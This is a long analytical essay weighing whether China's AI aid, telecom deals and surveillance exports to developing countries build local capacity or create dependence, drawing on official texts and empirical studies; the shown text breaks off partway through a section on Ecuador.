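# Does China's AI capacity-building for the Global South foster development or dependence?

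## What China offers and what the dispute is about

China's government and companies offer developing countries help with AI, including training courses, telecom networks, data centres, police surveillance systems and AI models that anyone can download. The government calls this capacity-building, a term for help that leaves a country better able to use, run, adapt and govern a technology itself. The help is meant for the Global South, a political label for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Middle East and the Pacific. These countries range from India to small island states, and their resources differ widely. Much of the hardware reaches them through the Digital Silk Road, a loose name for the digital projects, mostly carried out by companies, in China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme.

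Critics in Washington, Western research institutes, and African and Latin American civil society argue that much of China's AI assistance ties buyers to Chinese suppliers and strengthens repressive governments. Chinese officials answer that a few rich countries are on course to monopolise AI. Since 2023 the Chinese government has set out its offer in four main documents, which consist mostly of calls to action.

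### What the documents commit China to do

Xi Jinping announced the first document, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), at a Belt and Road summit that October. Nearly every paragraph takes the form "we should", "we call for" or "we oppose". Under it, suppliers of AI products should respect the buyer's sovereignty and obey its laws, and all countries, whatever their size or social system, should have equal rights to develop and use AI. China also opposes "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. That wording names no country but closely fits US controls on chip exports. On aid to developing countries, China writes only that "efforts should be made" and gives no sum, date or number.

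The second document is more concrete, though not by much. Foreign minister Wang Yi presented the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan in September 2024 at a UN meeting that China hosted jointly with Zambia. Geopolitechs' *Chinese Foreign Minister at UN* reproduces the plan in full. It has goals in five areas (infrastructure, industrial uses, skills, data and safety) and ten actions for China. The actions cover:

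- joint laboratories and AI infrastructure
- models for health care, farming and schools
- climate and conservation work
- a cooperation platform and open-source communities
- training programmes
- workshops for officials and specialists
- public AI literacy
- data in local languages
- data infrastructure
- exchanges on how to test and regulate AI

In eight of the ten actions, China says it is "ready to" act. It uses "will" for the other two, on training and workshops, and only the workshops have a number and a deadline, with ten due by the end of 2025. "Ready to" is normal diplomatic language for help that a partner must first ask for, but it also makes the promise nearly impossible to break. The plan also combines aid with export promotion, since the sentence on health care and farming also covers deeper cooperation "on AI industry and supply chain".

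Premier Li Qiang presented the third document, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025), in Shanghai in July 2025. Its thirteen points are addressed to everyone. The twelfth, on capacity-building, aims to "encourage leading countries in AI to take concrete actions", such as building infrastructure together, setting up joint laboratories, training people and holding events that match buyers with sellers. China is one of those leading countries, but it takes on no specific duty. The plan also calls for a "unified computing power standard system". A common standard could let buyers mix equipment from several makers, or it could favour whichever maker's equipment is already in place. The plan does not say who would write the standard.

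The fourth document is the treaty founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. China and 28 other countries signed it on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, describes a Council that makes decisions, a Secretariat that carries them out, and three priorities: capacity-building, matching supply with demand, and support for the UN. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from RCC, a body of post-Soviet communications authorities, also lists harmonising technical standards among WAICO's main functions. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will produce real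 pluralism or, in practice, the adoption of Chinese-led standards.

Eight more countries signed at the end of July. SESEC's list then had 37 countries: sixteen from Asia (including Russia), thirteen from Africa, five from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Europe. It includes Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa, but not India, Nigeria, Egypt or Saudi Arabia. By November there were officially 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify, according to the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun in Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). Guo described the organisation as still in preparation, so it has no record to judge yet.

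The most recent specific figures come from a speech Xi gave the day after the signing. He promised 5,000 training places over five years, AI cooperation centres with six regional groupings, and access for 30 countries to a Chinese AI system for weather warnings. Li (2026) reported the pledges for the state news agency Xinhua in *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body*.

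### Two resolutions that nearly everyone backed

The United States and China each led a resolution on AI through the UN General Assembly in 2024. The American resolution, A/RES/78/265 of 21 March, has "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems in its title. More than 120 countries joined it, by Geopolitechs' count, and China supported it. The Chinese resolution, A/RES/78/311 of 1 July, is about international cooperation on capacity-building. It had 143 co-sponsors, according to *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide* (Wang, 2024), and the United States supported it. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called the two texts "complementary" and the American one "more general".

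In *The Differentiated Global South* (2026), Cai Cuihong and Guan Hang of Fudan University in Shanghai point out that the US-led resolution also links AI to sustainable development, the digital divide and capacity-building, and that General Assembly resolutions are not binding. A government that wanted both trustworthy AI and access to it could therefore back both resolutions without spending money or choosing a side. This is probably the main reason governments backed both, so the 143 co-sponsors are weak evidence of support for China's wider programme.

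Washington and Beijing still disagreed about what should come first. Dohmen (2024), in *Assessing US-China tech competition in the Global South*, summarised a closed workshop of experts and policymakers at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Participants complained that China uses capacity-building to keep ethical standards off the agenda, and that it presents Western-style governance as a burden that holds poor countries back. Cai and Guan are concerned instead that developing countries have the most influence in the General Assembly, whose resolutions aren't binding, and the least in the technical standards bodies and export-control arrangements that shape markets. WAICO's work on standards could narrow that gap for its members, or it could move the real decisions to Shanghai.

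### China's case, and what its scholars add

China's official argument begins with inequality. Fu told a group of friendly states in November 2024 that AI must not become "a game for rich countries and rich people", according to Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese official language. Xi warned in his 2026 speech of a "new historical injustice" if the divide keeps widening. Cai and Guan cite figures that support the claim of inequality. The United States has over 4,400 data centres, while all of Africa has about 260. About 93 percent of people in high-income countries use the internet, against 27 percent in low-income ones. Private AI investment in 2025 came to $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though these figures exclude Chinese state money.

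On sovereignty, the Chinese government wrote in a position paper for a UN meeting in July 2026 that countries have "the right to independently choose their paths of digital intelligent technology development". *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) treats this idea of digital sovereignty as the doctrine on which China built WAICO. The right belongs to states, so a government that buys police cameras over its citizens' objections is fully exercising it. This is why rights groups use "digital sovereignty" to mean something else.

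Xi also asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. Read alongside the 2023 Initiative, his complaint is that Washington uses security as a pretext to keep technology from competitors and their customers.

Chinese scholars are often franker than officials. *China's AI Diplomacy and the Global South*, published by the Indian defence think tank IDSA, cites a Chinese commentator who expects mass adoption of Chinese platforms to make China the "mother ship" of every system built on them. The commentator presents this as a good outcome, but it is close to what critics fear.

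Cai and Guan go furthest. In a report for the same Shanghai conference at which Xi spoke, they argue that concentrated capital and models reinforce developing countries' dependence on "a handful of countries and large firms". They list Huawei Cloud and Alibaba Cloud with Google and Microsoft as companies that bring technology and jobs but also commit a country to their data standards and architecture. They recommend that cooperation agreements include clauses against lock-in, in which earlier purchases raise the cost of changing supplier later. They see the appeal of China's offer in its affordable infrastructure and open models, and they think that worries about technological dependence and data rules "warrant case-by-case evaluation". Their report carries some weight because it comes from a Chinese state university, which shows that the worry about dependence is not just an American talking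 point. However, they do not say which Chinese projects, if any, have locked a buyer in.

### The American case and American sales

The US government argues that countries that build on Chinese AI will come to depend on a rival power and absorb its rules. In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, and President Trump signed an executive order on exporting the "American AI technology stack", meaning chips, cloud services, models and applications sold as a package. The order required the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program, in which groups of US companies propose packages for foreign markets. Selected proposals can receive federal loans, guarantees and diplomatic backing. One stated aim is to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

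*China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, a US research institute, finds little diplomacy in the Action Plan beyond a promise to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. That is fair about diplomacy, but the US government also has a sales programme. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said that the United States wants the world to use the American stack "from the bottom up", starting with American chips. Stanciuc reported that by August US officials were drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps.

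So Washington is both a critic of China's offer and a competitor for the same customers. This doesn't make the criticism wrong, but a full stack from one American supplier would raise the same questions as a Chinese one about who controls it and whether it can be replaced. American firms were in these markets well before the exports programme. For instance, Microsoft and the Emirati firm G42 announced a $1 billion investment in Kenya in May 2024. Participants in Dohmen's workshop wondered whether US cloud companies could match Chinese prices.

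The think tanks explain how dependence would come about more fully than the official texts do. Dohmen's participants worried that a company already running a country's phone network and data centres could use that position to push its own AI applications. Basu argues that Huawei's place in many countries' systems gives the Chinese government leverage, and mentions allegations of hidden access for spying. Basu also grants that Chinese products are often cheaper and quicker to deploy, and that the training brings "important developmental opportunities". These arguments are mostly about what China could do with its position, and there is less evidence that buyers have adopted Chinese rules. IDSA says that Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines take part in the Digital Silk Road but have still drawn their digital regulation from their own traditions and from EU and UN models.

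In May 2026 Basu also wrote that developing countries had not backed the new institutions China was proposing. The WAICO signatures made that judgement out of date within two months. But signing requires little of a country, and many of the signatories also buy from American firms. Cai and Guan describe the usual pattern as a patchwork of European-style data protection law, cloud services from US companies, and infrastructure from China or a development bank.

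### Capacity, dependence and four questions

Both governments use "dependence" loosely, often for any purchase from the other side. A more useful, narrower definition is that a country is dependent when it cannot replace a supplier at a cost it can bear, which gives the supplier or its government power over the country. Under this definition, imports alone do not make a country dependent. For example, a ministry that buys all its servers abroad, but could buy the next batch from any of five makers, is not dependent on its current one.

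Capacity needs the same care, because it is harder to measure a country's ability to run a data centre than to count new ones. Cai and Guan divide capacity into infrastructure, research, capital and industry, skills, and institutions that can regulate. In their view, inclusion means that a country can evaluate models, regulate procurement, build datasets and get access to computing power, a standard that being a signatory does little to meet.

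Four questions turn these definitions into something that evidence can answer, for Chinese and American projects alike.

1. Can local people run, repair and change the system? These are different levels of skill. A two-week course may be enough to operate a system, while repair takes spare parts and documentation, and change usually takes access to the software.
2. Can the buyer change supplier at a bearable cost? The price of new equipment is only part of that cost. Staff need retraining, data has to move, and a tied loan, which the borrower must spend on goods and services from the lender's country, may rule out other suppliers from the start.
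3. Who controls the data, and who can cut off supply? A server on national soil settles little if a foreign company holds the administrator's password or can withhold updates.
4. Who gains and who is harmed? A government and its citizens can come out differently. Local police may master a camera network completely, which is capacity by any definition, and then use it against journalists.

A single project can bring both development and dependence. Suppose a health ministry takes a tied loan for a national patient-records system. Patients benefit from the first year because clinics stop losing files, and local engineers learn to keep the servers running. But the records are stored in a format that only the vendor's software can read, and moving them would cost more than the ministry's yearly technology budget, so the ministry has very little bargaining power when the vendor raises its maintenance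 fee.

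## Training, networks and cloud services: who can run them afterwards

### Training courses and what they teach

The Chinese government's own AI training is small. *BRI meets AI* (Mi, 2025), a commentary in the state newspaper China Daily, reports workshops in September 2024 and May 2025, with participants from nearly 80 countries and international organisations. The 2024 action plan had promised ten workshops by the end of 2025. The commentary, written that November, mentions only two, though there may have been others. Officials heard lectures on AI strategy and governance and went on field visits. Many particularly valued seeing how Chinese companies' AI systems work in Belt and Road countries, so the workshops partly served to promote those systems.

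Xi's training pledge of July 2026 is larger, but 5,000 places in courses and seminars over five years is only 1,000 a year, or about eight for each of some 130 developing countries. Eight well-chosen officials could help a small ministry write better tenders, but they couldn't staff a national data centre. Li lists the regional partners for the new AI centres as the African Union, the Arab League, BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, and the Southeast Asian and Latin American blocs. The weather-warning pledge covers use of the MAZU system but leaves open who will run it or adapt it to local weather.

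Chinese companies train far more people. Huawei, the world's largest maker of telecom equipment, says it trains over 3,000 young Algerians a year, three times as many people as the Chinese government pledges to train annually across the whole developing world. Huawei's figure appears in *Unpacking China's Digital Ascent in the Global South* (El Kadi, 2025), a study based on 107 interviews in Algeria and Egypt. The courses cover computing and networks in general. In Egypt, Huawei and three ministries set a goal of 100 academies and 4,000 certified people. Huawei describes the academies as capacity-building that links local talent to industry.

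In *How Huawei Succeeds in Africa*, Tugendhat (2020) reports a Huawei spokesperson saying that the company trains students in the hope that they become customers, "much like Cisco", its American rival. Tugendhat did 41 interviews in Kenya and Nigeria in 2018. Huawei's Nairobi centre estimated that it had trained about 1,000 people the year before. It had four lecturers and no digital records of its trainees. Phone companies that bought from Huawei typically got one to three weeks of basic training for their staff. One Nigerian operator first paid Huawei engineers to fix serious faults, then became less dependent on the company by hiring former Huawei employees, whom Huawei had trained, to do it instead.

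Both researchers found that trainees learn to install, operate and maintain Huawei's products, but learn very little about how to design their own. El Kadi concluded that the programmes added very little to technology transfer. In a working paper, Tugendhat was more hopeful about skills spreading to local firms. But after follow-up interviews until 2021, Tugendhat reported in the later journal version "no significant opportunities" for knowledge transfer that could upgrade industry in Kenya or Nigeria, and partly blamed obstacles within the two countries. Ericsson and Nokia also kept their research at home, so the limited transfer reflects industry practice more than anything specific to Chinese firms.

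Some of the more ambitious projects failed. A Huawei teaching lab at Strathmore University in Nairobi lasted little more than a year, and a $6 million innovation centre reported for the University of Lagos was never built. Tugendhat suspected that a Huawei "OpenLab" in Cairo had also failed, but El Kadi later interviewed an engineer who worked there. The lab adapts applications for local clients and leaves advanced research to other countries. In Algiers, Huawei and a local partner opened a phone factory in 2019, after the government had banned phone imports. It employed about 140 Algerians, who assembled kits made in China. Officials called the practice "disguised import" and banned the kits, and the factory stopped work in January 2021.

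Who can run a network probably depends more on maintenance contracts than on training courses. Since about 2008, African phone companies have increasingly paid equipment makers to maintain their networks, on contracts of two or three years. In Nigeria, Huawei held these contracts for both MTN and Airtel, and repaired Ericsson's radio equipment as well as its own. Local subcontractors did much of the work. Huawei Kenya estimated that it used about 2,200 subcontracted workers in 2018. So local people could run these networks and repair much of what broke, but Huawei kept the contracts and the chance they gave it to recommend more of its equipment. The phone companies also began to train fewer of their own staff.

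Subcontractors could in principle bypass Huawei and work directly for the phone companies. A Huawei engineer in Lagos expected many to do so within three to five years. Tugendhat's main example is American Tower, a US company that started in Nigeria as a Huawei subcontractor and then took over the upkeep of Airtel's towers and their power supply, while Huawei kept the monitoring and troubleshooting. American Tower had far more capital than a typical Nigerian contractor, so its success is weak evidence that smaller firms could do the same.

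### How a deal works

The Digital Silk Road label, which dates from 2015, does not reliably indicate where Chinese equipment went or who paid for it. Chinese companies entered African telecoms in the 1990s, when many governments opened the sector to competition, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Digital Silk Road and Africa's Technological Future*. *China's Digital Silk Road in Africa and the Future of Internet Governance* (Tugendhat and Voo, 2021) found that Chinese state banks lent more for African technology projects before the initiative's launch than after it. *AI cooperation under the shadow of China's Digital Silk Road* (Thibaut, 2026), an Atlantic Council report, describes the initiative as a flexible framework in which companies sometimes relabel projects they had already planned.

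The deals follow a common pattern. A government or phone company wants a faster network or a data centre and can't pay for it. Huawei, or its Chinese rival ZTE, offers to design the system, supply the equipment and build it. A Chinese state bank lends the money, usually as a tied loan. The borrower gets everything in one package and repays over many years. In 2018, for example, Huawei helped Telecom Egypt secure a $200 million loan for its 4G network, in a deal that involved the Bank of China and a Chinese export insurer. Telecom Egypt's chief executive at the time praised the simpler purchasing and the payment terms.

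Western suppliers struggle to match this. El Kadi notes that international agreements restrict Western donors from tying loans to their own companies, and that Ericsson and Nokia lack the capital to offer such loans themselves. Huawei's first African bids were also up to 15 percent below Western ones, and ZTE then bid 30 to 40 percent lower. But Arnold (2024), in TechCentral's *Africa needs China for its digital development*, thinks the finance attracts governments more than cheap equipment does. If so, a tied loan limits the choice of supplier before any technical lock-in begins, because a government that rejects the contractor also loses the loan.

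Suppliers increasingly sell several layers together: a network, a data centre, cloud software that shares out the data centre's machines, and applications such as tax or patient records. Suppose a ministry buys all four from one company, and the ministry's programmers write the applications to work with that company's database and login services. If the ministry later changes its cloud provider, the programmers have to rewrite parts of the applications, copy the data across and run both systems until the new one works. If it keeps the cloud software but wants another maker's servers, it must first check that they are compatible. Each added layer gives the ministry another reason to buy the next one from the same company. Thibaut calls this cumulative lock-in, but infers it from how the products fit together rather than from measured costs.

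Technical standards largely determine how strong this effect is. Phone networks follow international standards, so operators can mix suppliers, and many do. A senior manager at MTN Nigeria estimated that 55 percent of revenue came from customers on Huawei equipment, 25 percent from ZTE and 20 percent from Ericsson. MTN had traditionally bought mainly from Ericsson, so it had switched its main supplier to Huawei. Cloud services are harder to mix, because each provider has its own way of handling databases and logins. Buyers in Southeast Asia also have a strong reason to choose Chinese cloud services, which commonly cost 20 to 40 percent less than American ones.

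China wants its own standards to spread. Agbebi, Xue and Yu (2021) describe greater compatibility between Chinese and foreign networks as one aim of the Digital Silk Road. Thibaut writes that China has reportedly signed 108 agreements with 65 partners, linking finance for infrastructure, such as railways, to Chinese technical standards. These standards lock buyers in only if other companies can't build to them, or if the tender specifies details that only one supplier meets.

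### What lock-in costs

The following example is invented and does not discount future payments. A Chinese company offers to build a government cloud for 70, and a rival asks for 100. Each would charge 5 a year for service. The government takes the cheaper bid and saves 30. With five years left, the supplier raises the yearly charge. Switching suppliers would cost 40 for new equipment, moving the data and retraining staff.

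| | Service rises to 12 | Service rises to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost of staying for five years | 35 | 25 |
| Cost of leaving | 40 | 40 |
| What the buyer does | Stays | Stays |
| Saved on the original purchase | 30 | 30 |
| Overall result | 5 worse off | 5 better off |

The government is locked in either way, but it comes out ahead if the charge rises only to 10. The supplier's power is limited because above a charge of 13, staying would cost more than 40 extra and the government would leave. The government is therefore trading a certain saving of 30 for a possible loss of up to 40. Since the saving comes first, the deal is somewhat better than the table suggests.

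The rival could have raised its charge too, and a buyer who had paid 100 would have lost the 25 or 35 without the earlier saving. A cheap Chinese bid is therefore a bad bargain only if the Chinese system costs much more to leave, or if its supplier is more willing to exploit the cost of leaving. A package deal could well cost more to leave, which is the best economic argument against such deals. The simplest protection is to fix the service charge in the original contract, while the bidders are still competing.

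A supplier's government might also want something other than money. A buyer facing a cost of 40 to leave might prefer to do China a diplomatic favour. Evidence on this is mixed. Thibaut cites a study by Raess, Ren and Wagner, who found that countries receiving more of China's commercially oriented official finance vote more like China in the UN General Assembly. That finance covers dams and ports as well as networks, and shared interests could explain part of the pattern. Tugendhat and Voo looked specifically at technology loans to African countries and found very little relationship between receiving one and publicly backing Huawei at the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms.

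### What the networks did for people

African networks grew quickly while Chinese companies were helping to build them. Arnold found that at least 38 African countries worked closely with Chinese companies on fibre networks, data centres or technical skills, and reports that 3G coverage rose from 22 to 83 percent between 2010 and 2023. Chinese finance very likely sped this up, since the loans paid for networks that many governments couldn't otherwise afford. It is harder to say how much of the growth would have happened anyway, with European equipment and other lenders. The closest statistical evidence is a 2023 study by Ho, Narins and Sung, which El Kadi cites. It found that internet and phone use rose significantly in countries that joined the Belt and Road and its digital part. But governments choose to join, and those that do may already be planning to expand their networks.

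Coverage is also no longer the main obstacle. According to The Cairo Review's *The Digital Silk Road and Africa's Connectivity Future*, 960 million Africans have network coverage but are offline because they can't afford access. A basic internet phone costs the poorest households a month's income.

*The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa* (Hjort and Poulsen 2019), the best-known study of how faster internet affected African workers, compared places near the land-based cable network with places farther away, before and after undersea cables reached the coast. It found large increases in employment across 12 countries, mostly in skilled jobs. Roodman (2024), in a comment with the same title, reanalysed the data and attributed most of the effect to wrongly mapped locations, a change of satellites at the end of 2009, and a definition of "connected" areas that was finer than the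 data could support. These are serious problems, and the original estimates shouldn't carry much weight until someone answers them. *Digital Infrastructure and Local Economic Development*, which examined earlier and slower internet, found that night-time light in mid-sized African towns rose by 10 percent after they were connected. Both studies concern internet access in general, regardless of who built the network.

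Other researchers have studied Chinese projects of all kinds. Using household surveys from 10 countries, Guo and Jiang found in *Chinese Aid and Local Employment in Africa* that Chinese infrastructure projects raised local employment by two to three percentage points, mostly in the first two years. The effect faded after the third year, which suggests that most of the jobs were in construction. In *Chinese vs. World Bank Development Projects* (2025), Jerzak and colleagues studied whether each lender's projects made African neighbourhoods wealthier. Planners don't choose sites at random, so the researchers used satellite images to account for what the planners could have seen beforehand. They concluded that earlier studies had probably overstated the benefits of aid, but that Chinese and World Bank projects both raised wealth, with Chinese projects raising it more on average.

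Together, these studies make it likely that Chinese projects brought economic gains and that more people got online sooner. They don't isolate the effect of Chinese telecom projects on jobs or growth, and the gains from a road or a clinic may be a poor guide to those from a data centre.

### What African governments want, and what the contracts hide

Many African governments want their data stored at home. Senegal used a $79 million Chinese loan to build a national data centre at Diamniadio and bring back government data from foreign servers. TechCabal's *Should Africa be worried about Chinese tech dominance* (2022) points out the irony that Huawei supplied all the equipment. Georgetown University's *Huawei Helping or Hindering African Countries Secure Their Data Sovereignty* explains that governments equate local storage with digital sovereignty, but turn to foreign builders because data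 centres need money, skills and reliable electricity. Local storage does give national courts and police more power over the data, even where a foreign supplier still controls the system.

In 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde alleged that the Chinese-built computer systems at the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa had been secretly sending data to Shanghai since 2012. The African Union then installed non-Chinese systems, according to *African networks, smartphones* by MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. This is a documented case of a buyer leaving a Chinese supplier, although replacing the systems in one building is much easier than replacing a national network. The African Union did not cut ties with China after the allegation, and it is due to get one of the new AI centres.

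The African Union has a continental AI strategy, but many of its members have done little to put safeguards in place. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, found that only 26.8 percent of the countries measured had taken any concrete action on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. They worry about Chinese dominance in cloud services, where Huawei plans to invest $430 million in African data centres. They also worry about Microsoft and its Emirati partner G42, and see both China and the United States as engaged in something like a "digital land grab".

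*Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?* (2026), from the South African research institute SAIIA, argues that African sovereignty is "rented" until countries own more of the infrastructure, and recommends that they pool their resources. Pooling makes sense because a larger buyer can demand better terms. But ownership alone does not prevent dependence. Senegal owns its data centre and still relies on one company's equipment. El Kadi and Arnold both recommend buying from several suppliers, and Arnold also wants African governments to push for interoperability, so that one company's products work with another's.

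Governments may have more bargaining power than they use. Officials in Kenya and Nigeria told Tugendhat that fear of scaring off investors kept them from requiring foreign companies to share technology. Algeria applied pressure and got its phone factory, but the factory added little value locally. Governments should probably bargain for things that directly reduce dependence, such as documentation, training in repair and the right to move data in a usable format.

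Outsiders mostly don't know whether existing contracts include such terms. El Kadi found Huawei's infrastructure contracts in Algeria and Egypt hard to obtain, and its local subsidiaries don't have to publish accounts. Without the contracts, outsiders can't tell whether the service charge has a ceiling, who may log in remotely, what the lender can claim after a default, or whether the supplier must hand over the data when the contract ends. Nor can they redo a calculation like the one above with real numbers. In March 2024 Algeria's president, citing urgency and digital sovereignty, ordered that Huawei get the contract for a large government data centre without an open tender. No other company could bid, so there is no rival price to show whether Algeria got a discount.

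## Surveillance systems and their political effects

### What a government buys

A safe city system, which suppliers also sell as a "smart city", connects street cameras to a police command centre. Software reads number plates and matches faces against official records, so an officer can follow a car or a person from camera to camera. Huawei had put such systems in 700 cities in more than 100 countries by 2019, and ZTE in 160 cities in 45 countries, according to figures cited in Carter and Carter's *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (2025). These totals may be too high. Huawei told BloombergQuint that some counts include smaller "tactical projects" (*Huawei's Claims That It Makes Cities Safer Mostly Look Like Hype*).

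A Chinese state bank often lends the money for a surveillance system. Semafor's *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) describes a typical package as a $250 million loan tied to cameras from the Chinese maker Hikvision and a command centre that Huawei or ZTE builds and services. Western banks sometimes lend too. Ghana financed 8,400 cameras with $200 million from China's Export-Import Bank and $35.5 million from Barclays Bank of Ghana, according to the Institute of Development Studies' *Safety and regulating risks*. The national police or an emergency service runs the system, usually with the supplier's technicians on call.

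### Who buys Chinese facial recognition

For *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), Beraja, Kao and colleagues collected data on 1,636 export deals for facial-recognition technology from 2008 to 2021. They started from a Carnegie Endowment list of sources, then searched company websites and news coverage. China was the exporter in 250 of the deals and the United States in 215. For smart city systems alone, China had 158 deals and Germany 124. Most deals came from companies' own announcements, so the data probably omit unpublicized sales to dictators.

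China sells many products to many countries, so a count of its deals with autocracies does little to show whether it favours them. The researchers therefore compared its exports of facial recognition with its exports of other advanced goods among the hundred largest economies. For example, if China sold robots to 90 percent of both democracies and autocracies, but facial recognition to 40 percent of democracies and 62 percent of autocracies, its facial recognition exports would lean towards autocracies by 22 percentage points.

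Chinese exports lean towards autocracies and weak democracies by an estimated 22 percentage points (a coefficient of 0.22), while American exports show no such lean (−0.015). The size of the Chinese lean is uncertain. With a standard error of 0.10, it could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 42 points. China also sells to many democracies, which account for about half its deals.

Two further tests bear on why countries buy Chinese surveillance AI. Countries that received more Chinese aid were no more likely to buy it. However, autocracies and weak democracies were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to import it in a year when unrest was one standard deviation higher. Imports did not rise before the unrest, and no such pattern appeared in mature democracies or in purchases from American firms. The estimates are only about twice their standard errors, so this evidence is only suggestive.

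Beraja and colleagues also looked at elections in 46 autocracies and weak democracies. Where governments had imported more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, the quality of elections declined more. The researchers don't claim that the imports caused the decline, and think both may result from a government's decision to tighten control. Imports from the United States were associated with a decline of about the same size, though that estimate is less precise. This weakens the argument that only Chinese systems do political damage.

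### What happened after Huawei projects

To measure a purchase's effect, researchers have to estimate what the government would have done without it. Carter and Carter tried this for 153 Huawei projects, worth about $1.6 billion, in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. They used a method called synthetic control. A statistical model estimates how repression changed over time in countries of the same regime type that had no project. It then finds the mix of those trends that best fits the recipient's record before its own project, and extends that mix into later years. The estimated effect is the difference between this extended trend and the recipient's actual level of repression.

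The outcomes measured were internet filtering, internet shutdowns, social-media monitoring and arrests for political content online. All four rose in autocracies. The reported increase was 20 to 25 percent of the gap between the average autocracy and the average democracy for the first three, and about 10 percent for arrests. The share for filtering appears somewhat lower when calculated from the paper's own figures. Filtering rose by 0.28 to 0.48 points, depending on project size, which is 13 to 22 percent of the 2.22-point gap. Larger projects generally came with larger increases, which is consistent with the equipment having an effect. There was no consistent effect in democracies, although monitoring and shutdowns increased in those with weaker courts, media and civil society.

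The outcome measures are ratings by country experts, who might assume the worst wherever China is active. But other Chinese aid and arms sales had no such effect on the ratings, and separate ratings from Freedom House gave similar results. Secrecy is a harder problem to address, because the study lacks details of what most contracts contained and probably omits some projects. Any missing projects would make the estimated effect too small.

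Methodologists worry more about a bias in the other direction, because a government that has already decided on a crackdown may buy the equipment to carry it out.

Carter and Carter controlled for protests and coup attempts, but no dataset records rulers' intentions, which could explain part of the estimated effect. The link between unrest and purchases makes this a real possibility. The effect is probably real but may well be smaller than estimated.

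The study is also mainly about networks, since communications projects made up 90 percent of the value and all four outcomes concern the internet. Huawei's networks generally include devices that can inspect and block traffic. Researchers have found these devices in 72 countries, and evidence of their use for censorship in at least 18. The study's data stop in 2017, before many of the large camera systems were installed, so they provide little evidence about facial recognition in the street.

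The two studies disagree about buyers largely because they examine different technologies. Carter and Carter found that large, poor countries with existing Chinese aid got more from Huawei, and that regime type made no difference after controlling for such factors. Any government can use a cheap phone network, but facial recognition especially appeals to governments that fear protest. The studies probably disagree about aid for a similar reason. The Huawei projects come from a database of Chinese development finance, which is more likely to include countries close to Chinese lenders, while the facial-recognition deals include ordinary commercial sales.

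### Eleven African countries

In March 2026 the Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, and the African Digital Rights Network published a study of camera systems in 11 African countries. Inter Press Service's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026) reported that the governments had spent at least $2 billion. Nigeria spent over $470 million, Mauritius $456 million and Kenya $219 million. The true total is higher because the researchers had no figures for two countries and incomplete accounts for the other nine. Chinese companies supplied all 11 countries, according to Nyabiage's *Chinese surveillance tech rolled out in Africa*.

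The researchers found "no compelling evidence" that the systems had reduced terrorism or serious crime, but this doesn't show that the systems don't work. Suppliers' figures can't show whether they work either. Huawei told BloombergQuint that its marketing relies on information from customers, and that comparing crime figures before and after an installation can be misleading.

One of the study's editors, Wairagala Wakabi, runs CIPESA, a digital-rights group in Uganda. In CIVICUS's *African Governments Are Using "smart City" Systems to Monitor Dissent* (2026), Wakabi said that Uganda and Zimbabwe use facial recognition to identify and follow activists and protesters, and that the loans leave governments dependent on outside vendors for maintenance and upgrades. Wakabi believes none of the 11 countries has laws that adequately balance security and rights. The editors are campaigners as well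 as researchers, and some of their evidence shows that people fear misuse, not that it has happened. In Mozambique, though, they found cameras concentrated where the opposition is strong.

Uganda is the best-documented case. In 2015, President Yoweri Museveni received Kampala's first Huawei system, which had only 20 cameras, from the Chinese ambassador. In 2018, after gunmen on motorcycles had killed several prominent officials, Museveni announced a security plan that included electronic number plates, according to Human Rights Watch's *Uganda Rights Concerns Over License Plate Tracking* (2023). The government bought a $126 million Huawei camera system in 2019. By August of that year, about 2,500 of the 3,200 cameras planned for greater Kampala were in place, according to BusinessLIVE's *Ugandan police say CCTV system will cut crime, but citizens are sceptical* (2019). Herbert Karugaba, a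 former police investigator, doubted that they would help much, because Uganda's police were badly paid and had little training in investigation.

The most serious allegation concerns Bobi Wine, a musician who became Museveni's main challenger. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Ugandan police had put spyware on Wine's phone and that Huawei engineers, who shared an office with them, helped them read encrypted messages. A police spokesman denied that the police used Huawei technology to monitor the opposition, according to BusinessDay. If the report is right, the police needed Huawei's staff to use a capability they had bought, and neither the police nor Huawei had to consult the Ugandan citizen who was harmed.

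### Ecuador's cameras and Venezuela's card

The best evidence of a benefit comes from Ecuador, whose ECU 911 system, opened in 2012, combines emergency calls with police cameras. The Chinese state company CEIEC and Huawei supplied it under a $240 million loan backed by oil exports. Autonomía Digital's *The Impact of China's Digital Security Model in Ecuador* (2026) reports that Ecuador improved its emergency coordination but became dependent on the foreign provider, because of closed protocols, conditional maintenance and a limited ability to run the system alone.

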